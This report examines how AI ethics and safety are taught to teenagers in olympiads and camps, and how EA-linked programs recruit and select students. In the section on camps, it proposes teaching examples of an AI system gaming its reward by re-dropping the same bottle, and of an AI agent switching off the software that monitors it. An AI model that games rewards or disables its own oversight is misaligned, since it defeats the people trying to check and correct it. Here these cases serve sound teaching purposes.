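A computer can't so easily mark a student's view on whether anyone should build a face recognition system. Thoughtful people disagree about this, partly because their values differ, and a student shouldn't lose a medal for disagreeing with the jury. Language is another obstacle. IOAI's team leaders translate the tasks for their students, but the students' code doesn't need to be translated back. Essays would have to be translated for the jury, and the team leaders, who are best placed to do it, want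 their own teams to win.

Judges also find it hard to tell whether students believe what they write. Ambitious students quickly work out that an essay on AI ethics should mention bias, privacy and human oversight. Hurford's warning about students who please adults applies even more strongly when there is a prize.

Organizers have tried several ways around these problems. One national AI olympiad listed in *awesome ioai tasks* devoted one of the four problems in its final to ethics. The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad offered by SCO includes "ethical case analysis" in an objective-type exam for ninth graders. Such an exam is easy to mark, but each question needs a single correct answer, which favors cases so simple that students can guess what the examiner wants.

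A different olympiad, also abbreviated IAIO, brought 98 students from 24 countries to Slovenia in February 2026. In the practical round, they worked on sustainability problems. IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026) reports that the organizers encouraged solutions that were "fair, inclusive, unbiased and accountable", but doesn't mention any marks for this. Students under time pressure will probably focus on what earns marks.

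Essay judges can use a rubric. EngineerGirl's *2025 Writing Contest Rubric*, from an American program that encourages girls to become engineers, gives credit for considering the risks of using data and offering at least one idea for using it safely. High school entrants also need to show "thoughtful reflection" on developing and using AI safely. Judges are more likely to disagree about what counts as thoughtful than about whether an essay contains an idea for protecting data, so an organizer should break that line into things to look for, such as a specific failure, the people it would harm, a remedy and a reason the remedy might not work.

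Participants in Auburn University's AI Ethics Iron Bowl discuss real and hypothetical cases, an approach that high school organizers could adapt. Discussion makes it harder to recite a prepared answer, because judges can ask what would change a student's mind. It also takes far more of the judges' time than scoring submissions by running code. An olympiad could reduce that time by scoring everyone's models automatically, then asking only the finalists to explain how their systems might fail.

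## Putting safety and ethics into a general AI summer camp

A summer camp can teach about harm from AI more freely than an olympiad can, because it doesn't have to grade students' opinions. Most general AI camps do some of this teaching, mainly by discussing bias, privacy and people's tendency to trust AI too much. They rarely cover alignment or catastrophic risk.

### How much time camps spend on harm

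The TRAILS camp at Maryland, which costs $600, has the clearest timetable. After a week of online Python assignments, students come to campus for ten days. They spend three hours each morning on "Trustworthy AI Discussions & Mini-Projects" and three hours each afternoon on research. Up to 30 of the 60 hours on campus are therefore for trustworthy AI, though field trips and guest speakers take up some of that time.

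Stanford AI4ALL publishes no such breakdown. It is one of the university camps connected with AI4ALL, a nonprofit that tries to bring more women, students of color and low-income students into AI. The best guide to its content is *My Summer of Learning* (Mukherjee, 2025), a diary by a 15-year-old who attended that year with 85 other students. Mukherjee mentions some kind of harm on at least four of the ten days.

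| Camp | Length | Time for ethics or safety | Harms mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS at Maryland | 3 weeks | Up to 30 of 60 hours on campus | Untrustworthy systems, ethical dilemmas |
| TRAILS at George Washington | 3 weeks | Discussions during 60 hours on campus, with no separate hours listed | Unreliable AI output, social impacts |
| Stanford AI4ALL, 2025 | 2 weeks | Part of at least four days out of ten | Bias, loss of privacy, too much trust in AI, unsafe robots and cars |
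| Carnegie Mellon AI Scholars | 4 weeks | None listed | None listed |
| Inspirit AI Scholars | 25 hours | Part of the last 12.5 hours | "The ethics of AI" |

Carnegie Mellon's program is the longest, but its curriculum mentions harm the least. On weekdays, students attend classes, work on research projects, prepare for college and visit companies from nine until five or six. They discuss equity in STEM, and their projects have to use AI "for the betterment of humanity". Lecturers may well bring up safety, but families can't tell from the curriculum whether they do.

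Inspirit AI describes its curriculum as grounded in ethics, but the ethics discussions share the last five of its ten sessions with a group project, college and career workshops, a panel and a final showcase. Summer Discovery, another commercial provider, promises that its 2027 course at UCLA will take AI's "limits, risks, and human consequences seriously".

### What students do

At Stanford, students learned most of what they were taught about harm through their technical subject. Mukherjee's group worked on medical AI and heard from Roxana Daneshjou, whose lab studies how medical models pick up biases from flawed data. Daneshjou explained red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail, and automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine because it sounds confident.

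The group then tried to get a model to identify eight types of blood cell. The first attempt was right 11% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Mukherjee retrained the last step of the model and raised this to 83%, an impressive result for a ninth or tenth grader, but the model still got about one cell in six wrong. An instructor could then have asked which mistakes would hurt a patient most, and whether a doctor who trusted the model would notice them.

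Princeton's AI4ALL camp left more of the ethics until the end. *A Summer Camp With a Long Plan* (Klein, 2019) describes 32 students presenting projects on skin cancer, DNA, deforestation and fake news. The fake news group explained that some people use the term for any article they disagree with. Two other groups discussed Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells researchers used without permission. The camp also took students to Washington to meet people working on AI at the Federal Trade Commission. Students who didn't want to code could explore the ethics of their project instead. This made the camp more welcoming, but it also let the keenest programmers leave the ethics to other students.

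*Hands-on, Interactive AI Ethics Education in a STEM Summer Program* (Rahman and Hynes, 2026) describes a one-hour session on AI harm in a two-week STEM program at Purdue University. After a short introduction, each student trained a model with Teachable Machine, a free Google website that learns to classify images, sounds or poses from a few examples. In one demonstration, a model learned to tell pens from pencils using too few pictures and more of one than the other. It then classified an object shown through a webcam as a pen with 75% confidence. Students can add pictures of the class that had fewer and watch that number change, which teaches them more about unbalanced data than a definition would.

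Groups of four to six students then each received one of eight dilemma cards. The cards covered systems such as a mental health chatbot, a tool that predicts where crime will happen, and a home assistant that records conversations. Each group wrote down a decision and its reasons, then defended it to the class. The study's abstract also mentions Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, but the description of the hour includes only the other two activities.

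### An admissions model, step by step

A longer activity about college admissions lets students find the bias themselves. It comes from TechHive AI, a 30-hour program at Berkeley. *Authentic Integration of Ethics and AI Through Sociotechnical, Problem-Based Learning* describes how Krakowski, Greenwald and colleagues tried the program with two groups of high school students in 2021.

1. Small groups read 15 invented college applications and choose the best five. No two groups in the trials chose the same five. Students also noticed how long it took, so they could see why a college might want to automate the job.
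2. The class discusses which facts a model should consider. Schools in wealthy areas offer more Advanced Placement classes, for example, so a model that counts these classes will favor wealthier applicants.
3. Students open a ready-made model with invented records of past decisions. They choose which facts it uses and see how closely it reproduces those decisions. Many of the facts that make it more accurate turn out to be associated with having a wealthy family or being male.
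4. Students play *Survival of the Best Fit*, an online game in which the player automates a company's hiring and then discovers that the system is biased.
5. Students train a model on invented data with a gender pay gap. They decide in advance what a fair result would be, then judge the model on both fairness and accuracy.

A simple example shows why fairness and accuracy conflict. Suppose 50 students from a wealthy school and 50 equally able students from a poorer one apply for 25 places at a college. In the past, the college admitted 20 from the wealthy school and five from the poorer one. A model is "accurate" if it makes the same decisions as the college. Each place it moves to the poorer school causes at least two disagreements, since it rejects someone the college admitted and admits someone the college rejected.

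| Admitted from the wealthy school | Admitted from the poorer school | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100% |
| 18 | 7 | 96% |
| 15 | 10 | 90% |
| 13 | 12 | 86% |

The most even split has the lowest accuracy score, although the applicants were equally able, because the measure treats the college's old decisions as correct. Even a model that rejected everyone would score 75%. Students who work this out have learned to ask what a score measures, which is just as important in alignment.

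The Berkeley instructors had less success with a unit on social media. Students explored a tool that displays the associations a language model has learned between words, including biased ones. The tool had no connection to the social media problem they were studying, and the students found it hard to predict what harm the biases might do. When a lesson combines ethics and technical work, students need to see how one affects the other.

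### What the studies found

Of the 80 students in the Purdue program, 67 agreed to take part in the study. In their written answers, mentions of privacy and surveillance rose from 4 before the program to 15 afterwards, and mentions of misinformation rose from 6 to 10. Bias and fairness, which had not been a separate theme before, came up 18 times afterwards.

These increases are weaker evidence than they look. The second survey asked students which ethical concerns they now had that they "did not before", which prompted them to name what they had just heard about. Confidence in learning new technology rose only from 5.39 to 5.53 on a seven-point scale. Students also reported using AI to generate code, which was not part of either activity, so some answers probably reflect the rest of the two weeks.

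The dilemma cards have a similar problem. The question on one card was whether users should know that a chatbot isn't a licensed therapist, and a group answered that "users should know it's not a real therapist". The discussion of predictive policing is more convincing. One group argued that a system using only criminal records could not be biased, even though its card included a hint that it could be, and classmates replied that arrest records might be unfair. An organizer who borrows the cards should remove the hints.

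A much longer program at the University of Cincinnati ran for eight weeks at about 20 hours a week. *Building Pathways into Trustworthy AI (TAI) Technology* (Zhan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score on a test of 11 multiple-choice questions about AI rose from 6.43 to 8.87 among the 32 students who completed it both before and after the program. About two-thirds of the participants were already in college, so the results may not apply to a typical high school camp.

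The Cincinnati students also rated their confidence from one to five. Confidence in considering ethical dilemmas rose by 0.64, about half as much as confidence in applying machine learning (1.21). The largest increase, 1.51, was in confidence about pursuing a career in AI. So a program that teaches about harm every week can still raise students' confidence in building AI more than their confidence in judging it. Zhan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the students' work on fairness or robustness.

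Neither study had a comparison group. Surveys before and after a program can show that the same students know more or feel more confident at the end, which helps an organizer decide what to teach again, but not that the ethics teaching caused the change. Students may do better on a test because they have seen it before, or because of something else they learned that month. Purdue could easily have made a comparison, because its students rotated through the activities in three sections. The researchers could have given the same survey on the same day to a section that had finished the ethics hour and one still waiting for it.

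Smaller studies have had trouble collecting data at all:

- Krakowski and colleagues taught 24 students but obtained complete data from only eight. One student's questions about police face recognition became much more specific, but that is a single case.
- *Investigating Girls' Perspectives and Knowledge Gaps on Ethics and Fairness* (2023) covers a 90-minute workshop for 32 middle school girls. After the researchers added an optional survey beforehand, three of 17 girls answered any of it.
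- *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) compares anonymous paper surveys from before and after school workshops. The researchers could not match the two surveys from each student, so they could compare groups but not measure how anyone changed.
- *Teenagers and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a three-day bootcamp at which 35 of 60 students answered the final survey. Students engaged more with ethics than with deep learning, but found the quiz questions on ethics hard.

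The bootcamp result suggests that interest in ethics is easy to arouse and that organizers shouldn't mistake it for understanding.

### Why alignment is missing

None of the five camps in the first table lists alignment, loss of control or catastrophic risk. A lesson with "safety" in its title may not cover these topics either. The Australian workshops' "AI Safety & Data Privacy" lesson covered misinformation, deepfakes and the value of personal data. AI4ALL's *Changemakers in AI Report on AI Ethics and Societal Impact* includes work by an alumni group on "AI Agents & Human Agency", but the published highlights are about biased data and people who treat predictions as facts.

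Some general programs teach skills that safety researchers use. In the fifth week at Cincinnati, students saw models fail on unfamiliar data and on inputs altered to fool them. In a 2024 project at the University of Maryland camp, students tried to identify which features drive a model's decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, a simple exercise related to interpretability research. Students could do either activity without hearing why people worry about much more capable systems.

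AI4ALL's leaders have given two reasons for emphasizing other harms. Tess Posner, then its chief executive, told Klein that the real danger might be a biased algorithm that makes someone lose a job without anyone knowing, though it was easy to portray the danger as "killer robots". The other reason is recruitment. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, quotes Olga Russakovsky, a co-founder who helps direct the Princeton camp, as saying that fear of AI was "driving a lot of people away" and that the camp tried to reduce that fear.

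Posner was right that biased systems were already hurting people, and a camp can show students bias in minutes. That is a reason to teach bias, but a 60-hour camp has room for both subjects. Russakovsky's reason is more persuasive for a camp meant to bring new people into the field, since a frightening lecture on the first day could drive away the students it most wants to keep. But reducing fear can also change students' opinions. WBHM's *An AI divide is growing in schools* describes a 16-year-old who arrived at Princeton in 2025 thinking AI was "kind of creepy" and left "very supportive" of it. She may have had good reasons, but parents who would question a camp that made teenagers more afraid of AI should also question one that reduced their fear.

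Fei-Fei Li, who started the original Stanford camp with Russakovsky, told students in 2016 that AI could become the "Terminator next door" or take a more humane direction, according to *Stanford Hosts AI Camp for High School Girls* (Schaffhauser, 2016). She said the outcome depended on who built it. A more diverse group of builders may notice more of the ways a system could treat people unfairly, but they would still need to work out how to make a very capable system pursue the right goal.

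The best reason to cover loss of control is that students already think about it. Before the Purdue session, answers about AI escaping control were slightly more common than answers about privacy. The results reported afterwards don't include this theme, perhaps because the session was about other things. If a camp never mentions the subject, students are left with whatever they have picked up from films and social media.

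### A separate session or part of every project

A separate session is much easier to organize. Purdue taught all 80 students in three one-hour classes, with one researcher and three assistants, and the program's other instructors didn't have to change anything. Krakowski and colleagues object that separate lessons suggest to students that they can build a system first and think about ethics later. They also doubt that a popular exercise about sorting fish from trash helps anyone understand discrimination. Ethics lessons also tend to get less time, which may lead students to conclude that the subject is less important.

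As a compromise, universities have tried adding short ethics modules to ordinary computer science courses, as *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed found the modules interesting, and faculty thought the extra work was modest. None of these studies compares the approaches directly, so an organizer has to choose mainly by topic.

A general AI camp should cover bias, privacy and reliability within its projects, because students can find these problems in their own data and models. TechHive AI has students examine whether AI is the right tool, where the data came from, what the design can and can't do, and how its decisions will affect people. Every team can answer these questions about its own project, even if its members are more interested in coding.

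Projects can also cover some of alignment. In 2025, one of the Stanford teams simulated a robotic arm that sorts trash. Suppose an instructor had such an arm learn by trial and error, with one point for each item it drops into the right bin. Sorting ten items correctly would earn ten points, but the arm could earn 50 by repeatedly taking the same bottle out and dropping it back in, leaving the other nine items on the table. Students could then change the scoring and look for the next loophole. They would see specification gaming in a system they had built, without needing to discuss existential risk.

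The argument that such failures could become catastrophic needs its own session, because projects like building a blood cell classifier won't lead students to it. The session should come after the projects, when students have seen a system do what they asked for instead of what they wanted. It could start with a new dilemma card in which a company tells an AI agent to cut computing costs, and the agent switches off the software that monitors it. Students can discuss whether the agent did what the company asked, and what would be different if the agent were better at planning than the people who run the company.

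A two-week camp with 60 hours of teaching could spend half an hour a day on the four questions and two hours in total on loss of control. This would take seven hours, or about 12% of the teaching time.

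## Recruiting and selecting students

In 2021, the organizers of Leaf's first residential program contacted about 200 schools. They had no track record and a very basic website with stock photographs. About 70 students applied and 16 were accepted. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* concludes that even a program like this can attract very good applicants if it contacts enough places. Leaf had more than 50 times as many applicants for its winter 2026 courses, and most of the work is now choosing among them.

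### Where applicants come from

Recruiting through schools reaches teenagers who have no connection to AI safety, but it yields few applications. Leaf's first organizers got about one application for every three schools they contacted.

Olympiads are a more direct route to mathematical talent. Non-Trivial sponsored the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and mentioned this in its advertising. *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024), a notice from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, promised applicants a community of olympiad medalists. It identified alumni by their contests, including two who had created an algorithm "to align AI models". SPARC also draws students from this group, though fewer than its reputation suggests. SPARC says that three of the roughly 30 students at a recent camp had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

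Some programs recruit through people who already know the community. FABRIC advertised its 2026 camps on LessWrong and asked readers to send the link to anyone eligible. In 2024, Non-Trivial asked LessWrong readers to tell their old schools, and any gifted programs they had attended, about its program. This costs nothing, and a teenager may trust a recommendation from someone they know. But the schools that LessWrong readers attended are not representative of schools in general.

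In its outreach guide, the Atlas Fellowship (2022) offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student it went on to select, provided the student had not already applied. The guide also included posts for supporters to copy. The Atlas Fellowship (2023) told nominators that a nomination would not improve a student's chances, which is sensible because a reference from someone who stands to gain $500 isn't worth much. The payment still encourages people to nominate the most obvious candidates, such as olympiad medalists, who would probably have heard about the program anyway. An organizer paying for nominations could restrict the money to students from schools that have never sent an applicant, and require nominators to tell the student about the payment.

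Recruiting through alumni is cheaper and probably more persuasive. One of the testimonials on Atlas's website came from a 17-year-old Canadian who had made a video about the experience. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a resource page from Homerton College, Cambridge, recommends the camp on the recommendation of current Cambridge students who attended it. Leaf hopes its first international students will recommend its program in their own countries.

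How a program advertises itself also affects who applies. Leaf's home page, *Exceptional courses for exceptional students*, offers "Oxbridge/Ivy-style learning" and university preparation, and displays the crests of universities where alumni study, including Harvard and Oxford. It also says that students will learn to help others, but a teenager could easily apply just to get into a prestigious university.

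### What the tests measure

Atlas's application process had three stages in 2023. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on an online form, two to five hours on written answers, and 30 to 90 minutes in video interviews. The process for FABRIC's 2026 camps was similar, according to its *Application process 2026*. Applicants first filled in a form with a task and open-ended questions, and FABRIC suggested they spend no more than two hours on it. Those who passed this stage did about two more hours of tasks and then had an online interview.

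Puzzles let a student show ability without an impressive record. Atlas named an SAT score of 1500 or an olympiad medal as signs of ability, but told students who had neither to try its problems. In one problem, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone who has the gene analyzing someone who doesn't? The answer is yes, though many people say they can't tell. If Carmen has the gene, she is analyzing Darius, who doesn't, and if she lacks it, Brett is analyzing her.

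Non-Trivial has used harder questions. *Non-Trivial Questions*, an account by a rejected applicant (Manolidis, 2025), describes one from 2025. Five applicants each submit a number. Each applicant's score is their own number times the amount left after subtracting all five numbers from 50. The table shows what happens to one applicant when the other four all choose the same number.

| Applicant's number | Number chosen by each of the others | Applicant's score | Score of each of the others |
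|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 125 |
| 15 | 5 | 225 | 75 |
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 25 |
| 8⅓ | 8⅓ | 69 | 69 |
| 25 | 25 | −1,875 | −1,875 |

If all five choose the same number, they score highest with 5. But anyone who expects the others to choose 5 can score more by choosing 15, at the others' expense. The only common number from which nobody can gain by switching alone is 8⅓, where everyone scores a little over half what they would by cooperating. Companies racing to build AI may be in a similar position, since each gains by going faster and all of them bear the risk.

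Manolidis first chose 5 to show altruism, then switched to 25 to show mathematical ability. Manolidis arrived at 25 by assuming that the other players' numbers were as likely to add up to a negative total as a positive one, which is implausible if the players are trying to win. Both choices were meant to impress the grader rather than to predict what the others would do. Organizers who use this question should therefore ask students to explain their answers. A student might choose 5 out of generosity, because they hadn't noticed that 15 was better, or because they guessed that an altruistic organization would like it.

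Leaf and Non-Trivial compare students' puzzle scores with those of adults in general. Leaf reports that students accepted for its winter 2026 courses averaged the 91st percentile. Non-Trivial and Leaf report that the median for students accepted to Non-Trivial's Research Foundations Program was just below the 99.9th. These students are clearly very good at puzzles, but the second figure is less precise than it looks. A sample of 1,000 adults contains about one person at the 99.9th percentile, so any test needs a very large sample to measure accurately at that level.

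Puzzles can also put some applicants at an unfair disadvantage. When McIntyre announced the first Non-Trivial Fellowship, a commenter objected that its quiz included synonym questions, which are much easier for native English speakers. The quiz also showed applicants their scores, which the commenter thought would encourage them to guess at cutoffs and could make some feel inadequate. Organizers can avoid both problems by leaving out vocabulary questions and not showing applicants their scores.

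Programs differ on whether to select for altruism. Leaf selects for altruism, talent, agency and honesty, and asks applicants about making a difference. The Atlas Fellowship said it selected for rationality, intelligence and agency "rather than things like value alignment". Leaf's approach makes sense for a course about helping others, but altruism is much easier to fake on a form than mathematical ability. Asking what applicants have already done for other people, and who could confirm it, gives better evidence than asking what they believe. It also doesn't penalize generous students who disagree with effective altruism.

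### Dishonest and AI-written applications

Chatbots can solve the gene puzzle and write a thoughtful paragraph about ethics, so an application completed at home no longer shows what a student can do alone. FABRIC lets applicants use language models if they disclose which one and how, but discourages it because "we don't think they will give you interesting answers" and because it prefers answers in the applicants' own voice.

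Asking applicants to disclose the help they got is more realistic than a ban that nobody can enforce. But applicants who know that FABRIC prefers their own writing have a reason to hide that help. Application readers could reduce this problem by grading the answers before reading the disclosures.

Non-Trivial now excludes applicants it catches being dishonest. The students it accepted in 2026 had record puzzle scores. They may have been stronger applicants, but more of them may also have used AI without being caught, since Non-Trivial can exclude only those whose cheating it can prove.

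Software that claims to detect AI writing can't prove that an applicant used AI. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of honest applicants, Non-Trivial could falsely accuse about 75 of its 3,823 applicants. Short answers are especially hard to check. In 2025 Non-Trivial asked applicants for up to 140 characters that a human reviewer would recognize as human but an AI reviewer would classify as AI-generated. Manolidis had a chatbot write a five-line poem in which the first letters of the words spelled "HUMAN" in Morse code, with vowels as dots and consonants as dashes. Many detectors needed a longer text, so Manolidis pasted in the poem several times. Questions like this one make AI use part of the task, so reviewers don't need to detect it.

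A short interview is the best check for most programs. The interviewer can ask an applicant to explain one written answer and solve one new puzzle. Fifteen-minute interviews with all the students Leaf was about to accept in winter 2026 would have taken about 110 hours, compared with nearly 1,000 hours for everyone who applied.

Organizers may want to use AI themselves to review applications, since spending even ten minutes on each one would have taken Leaf 650 hours. Fortune (2025) reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI to produce data about applicants' essays and transcripts, and that it drew heavy criticism when its student newspaper reported this. The US association of college admissions counselors has since added a section on AI to its ethics guide that urges colleges to be transparent. Programs that expect teenagers to disclose their use of AI should also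 disclose any use of it in selection.

### How many get in

Leaf's winter 2026 cohort shows how the numbers shrink between application and certificate. The number of offers comes from the acceptance rate, 11.2%.

| Stage | Students | Share of previous stage | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 3,901 | – | 100% |
| Received an offer | About 437 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Enrolled | 368 | 84% | 9.4% |
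| Earned a certificate | 320 | 87% | 8.2% |

About 69 students turned down their offer or never started, more than the 48 who enrolled and didn't finish. If 92% had enrolled, as in the previous cohort, Leaf would have had about 30 more graduates. At the winter rates, it would need about 360 more applicants to add that many. Leaf blames time zones for the lower enrollment rate, so offering calls at more convenient hours could add as many graduates as a good deal of advertising.

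The next table compares this with other programs. Offers marked "about" are estimates by the program or come from its acceptance rate.

| Program | Applicants | Offers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf's residential pilot, 2021 | About 70 | 16 | 23% |
| Atlas Fellowship, 2022 | More than 7,000 | 128 | 1.8% (reported) |
| Leaf, summer 2024 | More than 3,500 | About 200 | Under 6% |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | 3,901 | About 437 | 11.2% |
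| Leaf, summer 2026 | 3,580 | About 483 | 13.5% |
| Non-Trivial's first stage, 2026 | 3,823 | 532 | 13.9% |

The Atlas acceptance rate comes from *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow*, a guide by Lumiere Education, which sells research programs to high school students. Lumiere is a weak source for the number of applicants. Atlas itself counted 111 participants in its 2022 programs. That count and Lumiere's figure of 128 selected students could both be right if 17 students didn't attend. With 111 places and 7,000 applicants, the rate would be 1.6%.

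Non-Trivial's Fellowship is far more selective than its first stage. Its 137 Fellows in 2026 equaled about 3.6% of that year's first-stage applicants.

A program's acceptance rate depends partly on how many unsuitable students apply, so parents and funders can't infer quality from a low rate. If Leaf had advertised more widely and attracted another 3,901 applicants, all unsuitable, its rate would have fallen to 5.6% without any change in the students it taught. A short, free application can also lower the rate, because students with little interest in the program may still fill it in.

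### Who gets in

Non-Trivial has published the most detail about its students. The numbers in brackets show how many students each figure is based on. Students qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) by doing well in an earlier contest, the AMC.

| Measure | 2023 Fellows | 2024 first-stage students | 2024 Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SAT score | 1564 (37) | 1533 (35) | 1558 (61) |
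| AIME qualifiers among those who reported AMC scores | 86% (7) | 72% (18) | 84% (37) |
| At an Ivy League or global top-ten university, among those admitted to a university | 67% (48) | 20% (20) | 43% (37) |

Non-Trivial gives Harvard's average SAT score as 1550, so its Fellows are close to the top of the range. But only some students reported scores, and those with high scores had more reason to report them. The samples are also too small for fine comparisons, since the 20% in the last row is four students.

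Non-Trivial's figures on gender and ethnicity are harder to interpret because they group "prefer not to say" with other answers. Among admitted Fellows, 46% said they were female, non-binary or another gender, while 54% were male or preferred not to say. About 14% said they were Black, Hispanic, Native American or of another ethnicity, and the other 86% were Asian or Pacific Islander, white, or preferred not to say. Leaf reports that about half of the students on its summer 2024 fellowship were female.

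The programs are international, but places are unevenly spread. Non-Trivial's 137 Fellows in 2026 came from 26 countries, and Atlas's 111 from 18. Leaf had applicants from more than 90 countries in winter 2026 and accepted students from more than 30, though some countries probably had only one or two applicants.

Neither Leaf nor Non-Trivial reports family income. About 42% of Leaf's winter families took a free place, which suggests that many were not rich, although Leaf gives a free place to anyone who asks. More than half of the two programs' alumni who have reported where they study are at Ivy League or global top-ten universities. Most of them were probably already heading for a selective university when they applied to the programs.

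### How selective to be

The main argument for selectivity is that mentors and places are scarce. A camp with 30 beds has to turn most people away, and a researcher who can mentor only one student will want one who can do research. Students also learn from each other. One Atlas Fellow said the program had the highest concentration of smart, thoughtful and interesting high school students they had encountered. Admitting students who can't follow the classes would make a camp worse for them and for everyone else.

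But organizers can't identify promising 15-year-olds very reliably. The closest evidence comes from selective discussion courses run by effective altruism groups at universities. At Yale, application scores did not predict how involved students later became. Scores can look useless among people who have already passed a selection, much as height predicts little among professional basketball players, but Yale EA said this could not explain its result because some of its comparisons covered nearly all the students in question.

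At the London School of Economics, the scores were moderately predictive. A commenter on the LSE EA results suggested that ratings of open-mindedness or commitment might measure how readily people give in to social pressure. If so, a program could select students who are easy to persuade and then count their agreement as success. Younger applicants have shorter records, so they are unlikely to be easier to judge.

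Even with a good selection test, a program can turn away many promising students. Suppose 400 of 4,000 applicants are promising, and a program accepts 60% of them and 6% of the rest. It would accept 240 of the promising students and reject the other 160, while also accepting 216 less promising applicants. Its overall acceptance rate would be about 11%, close to Leaf's in winter 2026. Non-Trivial found some promising students it had missed when Leaf sent back 23 applicants whom Non-Trivial had rejected.

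Wrongly rejecting an applicant does less harm if the applicant can still study independently, as Leaf allows. In summer 2024, Leaf gave full places to only about 200 of its more than 3,500 applicants, but a third of all applicants finished a five-week course. Camps have no equivalent for the students they reject, so they have more reason to spend time on interviews.

Selective programs also attract students who mainly want the prestige of getting in. Atlas hoped to free teenagers from worrying about prestige and told them it didn't want polished essays. A guide from Lumiere nevertheless recommends the fellowship for the prestige it adds to a college application, and gives ten tips for winning it, starting with test scores and olympiads. Lumiere updated the guide in September 2025, almost two years after Atlas closed. Students with access to coaching will do better on any test that stays the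 same for long, so organizers should write new questions each year.

Being more selective also narrows the intake if every program recruits from the same places. An olympiad medalist who reads LessWrong may hear about all of these programs, while an equally able student at an ordinary school hears about none. Organizers should try recruiting from new schools and countries before they raise their admission standards. They could also accept the strongest applicants outright and choose by lottery among those near the cutoff, where a difference of a few points on a puzzle test means little. The students who lost the lottery would be a fair comparison group for measuring the program's effects.

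## Being open about the cause with students and parents

Programs like Leaf select teenagers for talent and altruism, teach them about a few global problems, and then refer them to organizations working on those problems. This is recruitment, and most of the students are minors. Critics object that families don't always learn what a program is for, that money and prestige can attract teenagers who would otherwise have said no, and that impressive adults can persuade them too easily. They also object that a student who commits to a cause at 16 may give up other good ways to live. A program may deserve only some of these criticisms.

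### The argument over the word "convert"

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris suggested that younger people "might be easier to convert for a given level of recruiter quality". One commenter advised against the word "convert" because it could make people uncomfortable and damage EA's reputation. Shlegeris replied that it was concise and standard in marketing. Another commenter answered that marketers use "conversion" for a specific action, such as buying a product, and that without such an action, readers will think of religion. A third commenter worried more about policing language and proposed laughing at people who found the word insensitive.

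Organizers can easily drop the word, but they still have to decide what their goal is. One commenter preferred to give people information that helps them make better decisions "by their own lights". By that standard, a student who understands the case for worrying about AI, rejects it and becomes a nurse is a success, though an organizer who wants converts would count the same student as a failure.

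Parents can often tell a program's aim from what it measures. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, Harris compared Leaf's courses partly by how much students' interest in EA and support for trying to influence the long-term future had grown. Both measure agreement. A program could also measure whether students can explain the best case against its view, which would reward understanding whatever the student concludes.

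Another commenter thought Shlegeris had left out what parents think. Teenagers might read about EA and then give away their pocket money, move country or change their career plans, and their parents "might with reason" campaign against it. The commenter worried mostly that this would damage EA's reputation and make outreach harder for the next person. A better reason to tell parents in advance is that they are responsible for a 16-year-old in a way that nobody is for a 20-year-old, and they can't judge a program whose purpose they don't know.

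### What families read and what funders read

Programs describe themselves differently to different audiences. This is normal, since a teenager wants to know what the classes are like and a funder wants to know what they achieve. It becomes a problem when a program never tells families the main reason it exists.

The table's wording for families comes from ESPR's call for applicants, the Atlas Fellowship's 2022 pitch on LessWrong, Leaf's home page and a Non-Trivial fundraising page addressed to parents. The other column draws on grant pages, including Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* and one from the foundation Good Ventures, and on posts written for EA readers.

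| Program | What applicants and parents read | What funders and EA readers read |
|---|---|---|
| ESPR | Students "hone rigorous, quantitative skills" and learn techniques useful in all walks of life | Open Philanthropy expected the camp to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". Good Ventures lists a grant of $4,715,000 under "growing and empowering the EA community" |
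| Atlas Fellowship | Students can stop worrying about money and prestige and do something "that actually matters" | Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $1.8 million under growing the community focused on global catastrophic risk |
| Leaf | Courses prepare teenagers "to have a positive impact at university and with their career" | Leaf offers data on which models "actually change their trajectories", and Leaf estimates that it generates engagement more cheaply than 80,000 Hours |
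| Non-Trivial | Students do research that matters, and 57% of alumni attend Ivy League or top-ten universities | Non-Trivial described its mission as building a community to work on the most pressing problems, "currently existential risks like advanced AI" |

Nothing in the middle column is false. ESPR does teach quantitative skills, and the camp may not share its funder's hopes. A commenter on Shlegeris's post wrote that ESPR had changed and was not trying to maximize the rate at which students joined EA. A bank can sponsor a mathematics contest in the hope of hiring the winners without anyone calling the contest deceptive, but the bank's name is usually on the poster.

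The programs have not kept their connections secret. The Atlas Fellowship named Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund in the first sentence of its announcement, and ESPR's FAQ names Carina Initiatives as a supporter. FABRIC is less forthcoming about its other camp, PAIR. Its answer to the question of who runs PAIR and how it is funded describes FABRIC and its camps but names no funder, an omission that one added sentence would fix.

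Families can miss information that is technically public. In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (Harris, 2023), Leaf's director explained that the landing pages for two programs did not discuss effective altruism, but that Leaf's "About" page and FAQ did, for transparency. Leaf asked students whether they had already heard of effective altruism in a consent form it sent after offering them a place. Of the 120 who filled it in, 57 answered "No" or "Maybe", so almost half had applied without being sure they had ever heard of the movement behind the program.

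A student who doesn't know the term "effective altruism" has no reason to look for it in an FAQ. By the time the consent form arrives, the student has been through a competitive application and told family and friends about the offer, so a parent with doubts has to take the offer away. Programs can reasonably argue that most of the course isn't about effective altruism, and putting the term in the title of a mathematics course might mislead people more than leaving it out. But they could still state the connection plainly on the page where students apply.

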